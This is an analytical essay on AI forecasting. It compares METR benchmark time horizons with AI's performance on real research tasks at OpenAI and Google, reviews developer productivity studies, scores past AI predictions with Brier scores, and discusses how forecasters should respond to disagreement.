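METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks, as does most other evidence for fast growth. In November 2026, Ramez Naam compared benchmark results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He concluded that AI can reliably handle real tasks only about as long as a coffee break, and that it is improving more slowly on them than on benchmarks. If the first claim is true, it might mean only that the fast forecasts' dates are too early, but the second would mean that the forecasts are wrong about the pace.

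### Why a test task is easier than a job

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike a lot of real work. Tasks in HCAST, one of the sets METR used in 2025, also need little background and never require the AI to deal with another person, according to a description quoted in Second Thoughts. METR also rated how messy its longer tasks were, out of a maximum of 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Results were fairly consistent between METR's tidier and messier tasks, but none was as messy as a lot of real work.

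Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on one another, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether a finished job is any good. An accurate trend on benchmark tasks can therefore still mislead people about AI's progress on real jobs.

The mismatch was already visible in 2025, when the best model METR had tested had a time horizon of about an hour. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asked why AI had automated so little if it could do most hour-long tasks. Most emails take less than an hour to write, but billions of people still write them. Part of the reason could be that people underuse AI.

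METR has since started testing messier work. The update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the results. The results show that AI is much weaker at judgement than at coding, but one round of testing can't show how quickly its judgement is improving.

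### Marcus's objection to the 50% bar

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's best-known graph requires a model to succeed only half the time. He thinks unreliability is the main problem with generative AI, and a 50% bar doesn't address it. To claims that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the graph by solving nearly everything in METR's task set, he replied that models still have plenty of room to improve on those tasks if the bar is 80%, and more if it is 95%.

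METR's formula for success on tasks of different lengths shows how much the bar matters. With h for the 50% horizon and β for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon at success rate q is

h(q) = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 12 hours and β is about 0.6, which gives these horizons:

| Success rate required | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
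| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 95% | about 5 minutes |
| 99% | about 20 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR's set of 228 tasks is too small to measure 99% success, and a few faulty tasks would spoil the result. But someone who needs 95% reliability clearly shouldn't plan around the 12-hour figure.

Under this formula, if β stays the same from one model to the next, every horizon in the table is a fixed fraction of the first, so they all grow at the same rate. Requiring a higher success rate then delays each milestone but doesn't slow the growth. Marcus is right that we don't know whether the curves at 95% or 99% will keep rising, but to show that reliability is improving more slowly than the headline figure, he would need evidence that β is falling.

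How much reliability matters depends on how long the AI's output takes to check. A reader of Marcus's essay argued that 50% success is transformative for researchers who review everything before using it, but disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers. Suppose a job takes a person T hours, the AI succeeds with probability p, and checking takes c hours. If the person redoes every failed attempt, the average time is c + (1 − p)T, so the AI saves time whenever c is less than pT. For an eight-hour job with 50% success, the average is five hours if checking takes one hour, but nine if checking takes five, which is longer than doing the job without the AI.

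Marcus also objects that the graph covers only software tasks. It doesn't show that Mythos can do most things that take a person 16 hours, or even that it can watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. He expects the recent methods to work best in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

### Naam's comparison

Using the stricter 80% success rate, Naam estimates that AI can complete real tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He also estimates each company's benchmark horizon from its model's ECI score, using the rule that five points double the horizon. The benchmark horizon is 41 times the real-task horizon at Google and 33 times at OpenAI, which implies benchmark horizons of about 6 and 9 hours.

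AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress, is less accurate. Naam says it overestimates the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

The nine-hour benchmark figure is estimated rather than measured. It is nearly three times the 3.1 hours that METR published for Claude Mythos Preview in May, so the 33-fold gap partly depends on the ECI rule still working for newer models. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. He says uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't much affect his conclusions.

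His comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. Yet Anthropic is the company for which METR reported the strongest acceleration.

### How OpenAI counted and timed the tasks

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier sorted tasks by the estimated time a human would need, but OpenAI didn't time people doing the same work. The company calculated success rates only for tasks whose outcome it could establish, and it left out any point on the graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

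Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes some of the messiest work, since it is often hard to tell whether such work has succeeded. OpenAI's success rates may therefore be too high for research as a whole. The estimated times are also uncertain. If the classifier's estimates were consistently twice the true length, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be.

In the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The November figures use an updated method and count tasks that agents completed without intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This is closer to METR's tests, in which models work alone. It can also be harsh, since a researcher might step in to save time when the agent would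 eventually have succeeded.

A single time horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's estimates for August to October from EconoTimes's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Its rows mix broad categories with specific jobs.

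| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents did worst at some kinds of programming, even though their benchmark scores are most impressive in programming. Those jobs may be longer. They may also require knowledge of a company's large codebase, which self-contained tests don't require.

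Google's data can't show a trend, because they cover only one period. But *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name, supports Naam's general view. It finds no significant acceleration of the whole AI research and development process, though AI is automating some parts of the work.

### Why a constant gap only delays the curve

A large gap between benchmarks and real work says nothing by itself about the pace of progress. Let B be the benchmark horizon, R the real one, and g the gap between them, so that R = B/g. Taking logarithms gives

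log₂ R = log₂ B − log₂ g.

If g is constant, real work follows a line parallel to and below the benchmark line. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings (log₂ 33). With a doubling every four months, real work would reach any given level about 20 months after the benchmark did. Naam makes the same point himself, noting that even a 100-fold difference is only seven doublings.

A widening gap matters much more. The next table starts from a real horizon of 16 minutes and a 33-fold gap, and assumes the benchmark horizon doubles every four months.

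| Doubling time on real work | Gap after two years | Time until real tasks reach one work week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33-fold | 2.4 years |
| 8 months | 264-fold | 4.8 years |
| 12 months | 528-fold | 7.2 years |

People who cite Naam's work often need the gap to be widening for their argument to hold. Hanania, for example, used one of Naam's charts to answer a critic who had predicted very short timelines by extrapolating METR's time horizons and the ECI. A constant gap would add less than two years to the critic's forecast, while a widening gap like the one in the bottom row would mean the critic's method doesn't work for real tasks.

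Part of the 33-fold gap may also come from how people estimate task lengths. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam reports that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the company's systems, a 16-minute task there could be a 160-minute task on METR's scale. The gap would then be about 3.3-fold, or seven months of progress at a four-month doubling time. This would change the estimated task length but not its growth rate, as long as experts' advantage stays the same.

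### Whether the gap is widening

Naam says the gap is growing rapidly. His main evidence is that OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The calculation below applies METR's formula to the two pairs of figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range.

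| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The same data show fast growth at 50% success and almost none at 80%. OpenAI's version of the ECI has been rising by 16.4 points a year, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months. The gap between that trend and the results on real work is widening about sixfold a year at 80% success, but only about 1.8-fold at 50%.

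The two rates differ because the fitted curve became shallower, with β falling from about 1.0 to 0.66. It became shallower because OpenAI's agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. Marcus would need to find this pattern, in which reliability on short tasks improves more slowly than the ability to sometimes finish long ones.

It is also very fragile. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would have been almost the same, at 2.3 hours, but the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time six months instead of 19. Doing worse on long tasks would have made the agents look more reliable. The calculation uses only tasks longer than two hours to estimate a horizon of a few minutes, so success rates on short tasks would be much better evidence. The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes,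 but this is partly luck, because he adjusts for faulty tasks and the calculation doesn't.

Faulty tasks can greatly shorten the horizon measured at 80% success. Suppose one request in ten is so unclear that no agent could satisfy it. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed on 89% of the others. On the October curve, this would reduce a horizon of 16 minutes to about 6. If researchers wrote vaguer requests as they came to trust the agents, the measured horizon could stop growing even while the models improved. Naam's adjustment corrects for this only if his estimate of the share of faulty tasks is right for each month.

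Four months is also a very short time in which to measure a growth rate. From June to October, a quantity that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2, and one that doubles every 12 months grows by a factor of about 1.26, so the two differ by a factor of about 1.6. If each of the two readings has noise of a factor of 1.3, a result that exactly matches the slower rate is only about 2.2 times as likely under that rate as under the faster one. With noise of a factor of 2, it is 1.1 times as likely, which is almost no evidence. After two years, such a result would be 55 times as likely under the slower rate, even with the larger noise.

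### Whether researchers changed what they delegated

A shift to harder tasks can hide a lot of progress. Suppose that in March 80% of tasks are tidy and 20% are messy, and agents succeed on 50% of the tidy ones and 10% of the messy ones. Their overall success rate is 42%. By October they succeed on 70% of tidy tasks and 25% of messy ones, but 60% of tasks are now messy. Their overall success rate is 43%, so they seem to have barely improved, although they have become much better at both kinds.

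OpenAI's September report gives some evidence of such a shift, finding that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length corrects for the increase in length but not for the move to higher-level work, since a three-hour planning task may be much harder for an agent than three hours of routine coding.

But the change could also have made progress look faster. The same report found especially notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work at which agents later did best. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's own warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement. We can't tell which effect was larger without knowing each month's mix of tasks, so a shift to harder work doesn't fully answer Naam.

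A company could settle this with fairly little effort by saving a random sample of real tasks from one month, with their original files and instructions, and having each new model attempt them. Researchers who know the code could time themselves on some of the tasks. The tasks would be as messy as real work, but changes in what people delegate to models wouldn't affect the results.

For now, Naam has good evidence of a large gap at 80% success and only weak evidence that it is widening.

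### What short horizons mean for the fast forecasts

The forecasters Naam criticises had partly anticipated his objections. He acknowledges that METR knew experts were faster than its reference workers, and that AI 2027 warned of a possibly significant gap between benchmark and real tasks. Lifland and colleagues now use how much AI speeds up engineers instead of the time horizon. A 16-minute horizon on real tasks would therefore contradict their current forecast only if an AI with that horizon couldn't speed up engineers much.

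OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents very useful anyway. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. An agent that fails more than half the time on long tasks can still save a lot of work if researchers run several at once and check the results quickly.

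These answers also suggest that OpenAI may still be some way from the Automated Coder milestone. Forty per cent of a team is a large loss, but the milestone requires a company to prefer losing all its human software engineers to losing its AI. The comparison is loose because the survey asked about research teams and a hypothetical three-month loss.

Other parts of OpenAI's November report support Naam's view. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and that agents still struggle to plan experiments. Researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas for the newer model with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

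### What happens when people work with AI

Productivity studies measure how much people get done, so they don't have to define a time horizon. In a METR experiment from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The best models at the time had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's benchmark, so a horizon of that length didn't guarantee that AI would save skilled people time.

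METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each.

| Developers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, later study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
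| New developers, later study | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours without it.

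Withholding a few such tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 50% of the time on four of them and 5% on the rest. The true saving is 23%. If the developer withheld three of the four tasks with a 50% saving, METR would measure a saving of only about 11%.

METR therefore thinks the later estimates are probably lower bounds, and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement. Developers' hours were also hard to count when they worked on something else while an agent was running, and one developer completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

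Even a large gain in coding may not produce as much finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. As a rough illustration, suppose AI makes programmers 2.8 times as fast at writing code and leaves everything else unchanged. If writing code takes up a share f of the work, total output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/2.8).

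This equals 1.3 when f is about 36%. The two findings would therefore be consistent if coding were a little over a third of the work needed for a release, with design, testing and coordination making up the rest. Developers may also be writing more code for each release, in which case some of the extra activity isn't progress.

If AI took over none of that other work, even infinitely fast coding would multiply output by only 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.6. Coding benchmark scores could then keep growing fast for years with little further effect on releases. For output to keep up, AI would also have to improve at the parts of the job that METR's new judgement tasks are meant to measure.

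## Scoring the forecasts already made

The target dates of many AI forecasts have now passed, so we can also judge the two sides by how their earlier predictions turned out. This is fair only if we score all of a forecaster's predictions, including the forgotten ones.

### How the Brier score works

The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is

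(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all their questions.

Suppose an event really has a 70% chance. One forecaster says 70%, and a second, who is overconfident, says 90%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average |
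|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p gets an average score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The best (lowest) average comes when p equals q, so forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging.

But the overconfident forecaster has a 70% chance of getting the better score on any one question, so a single hit or miss is very weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. The expected difference of 0.04 between their average scores would reach twice its standard error only after about 84 independent questions.

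A few confident mistakes can also dominate an average. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), expert forecasters had a median score of 0.0225 on 157 questions, so half of their forecasts were within 15 percentage points of the outcome. Their mean score was 0.157, seven times as high. The paper compares their median with a score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3 and concludes that the experts were far better. If o3's score is a mean, the comparable expert score is 0.157, which is slightly worse than o3's.

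### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament between June and October 2022 in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

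| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% every time. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because all four events happened, which favors whoever gave higher probabilities.

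On other technologies, participants were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate here. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

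Individual participants also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than the algorithm. This supports using extrapolation as a default, although many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, where extrapolation is bound to do well.

Some tournament participants expected spending on AI training to level off. One team wrote that "growth might be slowing down now", and another thought costs had already flattened. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, while Epoch AI put the cost of the largest reasonable training run of 2023 at $60 million.

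That mistake also affects longer forecasts. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers on spending and algorithmic progress into an Epoch AI model of when AI will transform the economy, the median date moved from 2036 to 2065. Slower growth in spending accounted for more of the delay than any other input. The Wharton curve erred in the same direction by putting the levelling off in 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel also seems to have been too cautious. Its median expert predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours in May. On a logarithmic scale, that was almost 90% of the growth expected between April and December.

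This alone doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated, because good forecasters should see results above their median half the time. A result above their 90th percentile would be stronger evidence. But this is the second time the institute's forecasters have predicted slower AI progress than occurred.

Forecasters closer to the field have made the same mistake. Ajeya Cotra published predictions for 2026 in mid-January. By early March, she writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her forecast for the 50% time horizon already looked too low. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. That summer she decided this prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed, which shows that forecasters can struggle to score even their own predictions.

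### Forecasts that ran late

Other forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue, predicting only about half of what it turned out to be. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI doesn't think the overshoot on benchmarks is a reason for forecasters as a group to change their views much.

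The best-known fast predictions did much worse. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. It marked these four as missed:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
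- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The Ledger is an anonymous website that collects the "loudest" predictions, so its tally is weak evidence about forecasts of fast progress in general. Most of these predictions also lack a probability, which makes them hard to score. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one that can be scored. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. None did, so his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36.

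Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and judged the optimists more favourably. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts and his own forecasts of March 2025 had also been too slow. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He says a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

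That correction allows for waits up to three times as long as the leaders expected. For something they expect in two years, it would give a range of two to six years.

Sceptics have made some successful predictions as well. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Gary Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, by the end of 2025. The bet itself runs to the end of 2027. Nobody seems to have demonstrated such a system by the end of 2025, so Marcus was very probably right. But the tasks include writing prize-winning books and making Nobel-level discoveries, and many people who expected fast progress would have agreed with his prediction, so its success is only weak evidence against them.

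A bet about revenue could be more informative. In an online discussion in May 2026, a sceptic offered to bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be below $125 billion at the end of the year and below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. If revenue kept growing as it had over the previous three years, it would exceed both figures, so the two sides expect different results.

### How closely AI has followed AI 2027

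Among forecasters who expect fast progress, the AI Futures Project has published the most detailed record. Its scenario AI 2027, from April 2025, included many numbers and dates. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each prediction by pace, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

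In February 2026 the project put the overall pace at about 65%, averaging by category. Counting every prediction equally gives higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and most of those were roughly on pace. The project preferred to average by category because it thinks computing power is a weaker indicator of how capable AI is.

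The score for the time horizon forecast depends on which version you use. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the project's published graph, which contained an error. The first figure is a better test of the model, while the second is a better test of what readers were told to expect.

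In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Some of the rise may come from a change in the questions, because the new estimate leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions makes sense when estimating the current pace, but it means the new figure isn't directly comparable with the old one.

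The project graded its own work, and a pace score doesn't measure whether its probabilities were right. Still, readers could see its mistakes because it had published specific numbers. It also acknowledged mistakes that a pace score can't capture. For example, the scenario put the leading American companies three to nine months apart, but the gap was at most two months. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects, which had not happened by August.

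Kokotajlo also published an earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, covering the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly everything right, but its author, Scott Alexander, helped write AI 2027 and isn't a neutral judge. Alexander lists three errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports in 2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game *Diplomacy* in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that didn't arrive.

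### What the November revisions say about the forecasters

METR's report on Anthropic sharply changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) moved from about 2030 to 2027. According to Zvi, Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that METR and others observed. The project had expected AI's contribution to research to lag behind the AI 2027 scenario, but if METR is right, it is now five months ahead.

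Both forecasters have changed their minds many times before. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives these median dates for AGI, which they now define roughly as AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
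| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

A large revision can be perfectly rational. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI is already speeding up research strongly, in which case a result like METR's would have a 30% chance. If AI isn't doing so, the result has a 1.1% chance. The overall chance of the result is then

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.011 ≈ 0.04.

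Once the forecaster sees the result, the probability of a strong speed-up should rise from 10% to 0.03/0.04, or 75%.

A 4% surprise also doesn't prove that the forecaster was overconfident. Someone who follows 20 independent indicators has a 56% chance of seeing at least one result that unlikely, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. To judge Kokotajlo's calibration, we would need to know how often the other events he gave a 4% chance have happened.

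Zvi thinks a major revision after reading METR's report is probably wise, but that needing one shows an earlier mistake. He asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, since the companies had already been saying that AI was speeding up their research. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

His argument rests on a sound principle. A forecaster who expects to move their date earlier next month should move it now, so successive revisions shouldn't go in a predictable direction. But from 2021 to April 2025, Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five being earlier would have been 1 in 32. This suggests he was reacting too slowly, though five revisions are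 not many.

His dates then moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, so he hasn't steadily become more alarmed. It was also reasonable for him to give an outside investigation more weight than a company's claims about itself. In August, Anthropic had publicly said that it didn't yet believe its research speed had doubled. The public evidence was therefore mixed, which weakens Zvi's criticism.

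The project's August update provides better evidence of overconfidence. Kokotajlo made three estimates of when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The estimates were close together, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the project admits that he and his colleagues may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. The estimates' agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates.

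The next revision will test whether the forecasters also respond to evidence of less acceleration. OpenAI's data came out soon after METR's report and suggested much less acceleration. If METR's estimate, which METR says could be as low as 1.3 times, was enough to move the forecasters' dates by three years, they should be willing to move them part of the way back if other companies show nothing similar.

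### Why track records can't settle the dispute

AI forecasts provide far fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. In 2022, superforecasters and experts made forecasts on the same four AI questions. If the questions had been independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they amount to one question, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

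Asking more questions doesn't solve this. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.2, the result can never exceed five, however many benchmarks a survey includes. Distinguishing the two forecasters in the earlier example would take 84.

The forecasters aren't independent either. In August, Kokotajlo assumed that AI's speed-up of programmers was growing more slowly than Anthropic's surveys implied, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. METR later found much more acceleration at Anthropic than Greenblatt had expected. Lifland says one of his earlier revisions came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Because these forecasters influence each other, a revision they all make in the same direction is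 little more evidence than a revision by one of them.

Accurate predictions about benchmarks may also be weak evidence for the larger claims. In the February grading of AI 2027, the time horizon was roughly on pace by one measure, but AI's contribution to research was well behind. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks to humanity by 2100, so identifying the most accurate participants wouldn't have shown which long-term view to believe.

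Tournament questions are also clearer than questions about AGI and resolve sooner. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that experts word them carefully so that the answer is clear, which rarely happens outside tournaments. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Even 300 days is short compared with the decades that many AGI forecasts cover.

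Forecasting skill may not carry over to conditional questions either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, will that follow?" than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, so nobody will be able to score them if companies or governments do slow it.

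More of the 2022 questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts' Brier score will be better by 0.15. If he hasn't, the superforecasters' score will be better by only 0.008, and the result will favour them by a Bayes factor of 1.09.

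## Responding to disagreement between informed forecasters

Track records don't settle the dispute, so people still have to decide what to do when two good forecasters disagree. Suppose one forecaster, Ana, gives a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will exist by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, and another, Ben, gives 10%. They have read the same research, and each considers the other about as careful as themselves. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, but disagree about whether both can be reasonable and how much each should change their forecast after learning the other's.

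### Whether the same evidence can support both numbers

Permissivism is the view that one body of evidence can rationally support more than one degree of belief. If it is false, at least one of Ana and Ben has misjudged the evidence.

In *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), the philosopher Roger White argues against permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make either of two opposing beliefs rational. If the evidence in a trial would let a rational juror conclude either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, a juror could skip deliberating and take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random, since either would be rational. White argues that if careful reasoning could lead to either answer, the juror has no more reason to trust it than to trust the pill. That seems absurd, so he concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

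This argument works best against the view that the same evidence can support opposite conclusions. It is less convincing when two people's probabilities differ only slightly. In *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013), Thomas Kelly finds it hard to believe that anyone whose confidence is very slightly off the ideal must be unreasonable. But that doubt would excuse a gap between 60% and 61% more easily than one between 60% and 10%.

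Miriam Schoenfield's reply in *Permission to Believe* (2014) also applies to large gaps. She says people have different epistemic standards, or ways of getting from evidence to beliefs, and each person thinks their own standards are the most likely to lead to the truth. Ana therefore has good reason to refuse the pill, which could give her a belief that is poorly supported by her own standards. She can still accept that someone with Ben's standards would be rational to reach his conclusion.

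Forecasters can differ in this way because they start from different defaults. Suppose Ana's default is that recent trends continue, and before looking at the detailed evidence she gives a SAR by the end of 2027 a 20% chance. Ben starts from how rarely a new technology takes over a whole profession within two years, and gives it 1.8%. They then agree that the evidence has a Bayes factor of 6 in favour of a SAR:

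- Ana's odds go from 0.25 to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is 60%.
- Ben's odds go from 0.0183 to 0.0183 × 6 ≈ 0.11, which is 10%.

The two forecasters agree about all the evidence and neither has made an arithmetic mistake, so Schoenfield could call both forecasts reasonable. White could answer that one of their default assumptions must be worse than the other.

White has a point, because evidence bears on defaults too. Ben should doubt his default if his way of choosing it would have given almost no chance to the progress AI has made since 2019, and Ana should doubt hers if trends like this one usually break within a few years. But nobody has enough comparable cases to show that the right starting point is 20% rather than 1.8%. Even if an ideal reasoner would find a single correct default, real forecasters can't yet identify it, so it would be unfair to call Ana or Ben unreasonable for the default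 alone.

More evidence should bring Ana's and Ben's estimates closer. If they saw evidence with a Bayes factor of 100, Ana would be at 99% and Ben at 92%. But this requires them to agree on what the evidence shows, and people with different defaults often don't. Ben might attribute a surprisingly good benchmark result to a flaw in the benchmark, while Ana takes it at face value.

### How far to move towards an equally good judge

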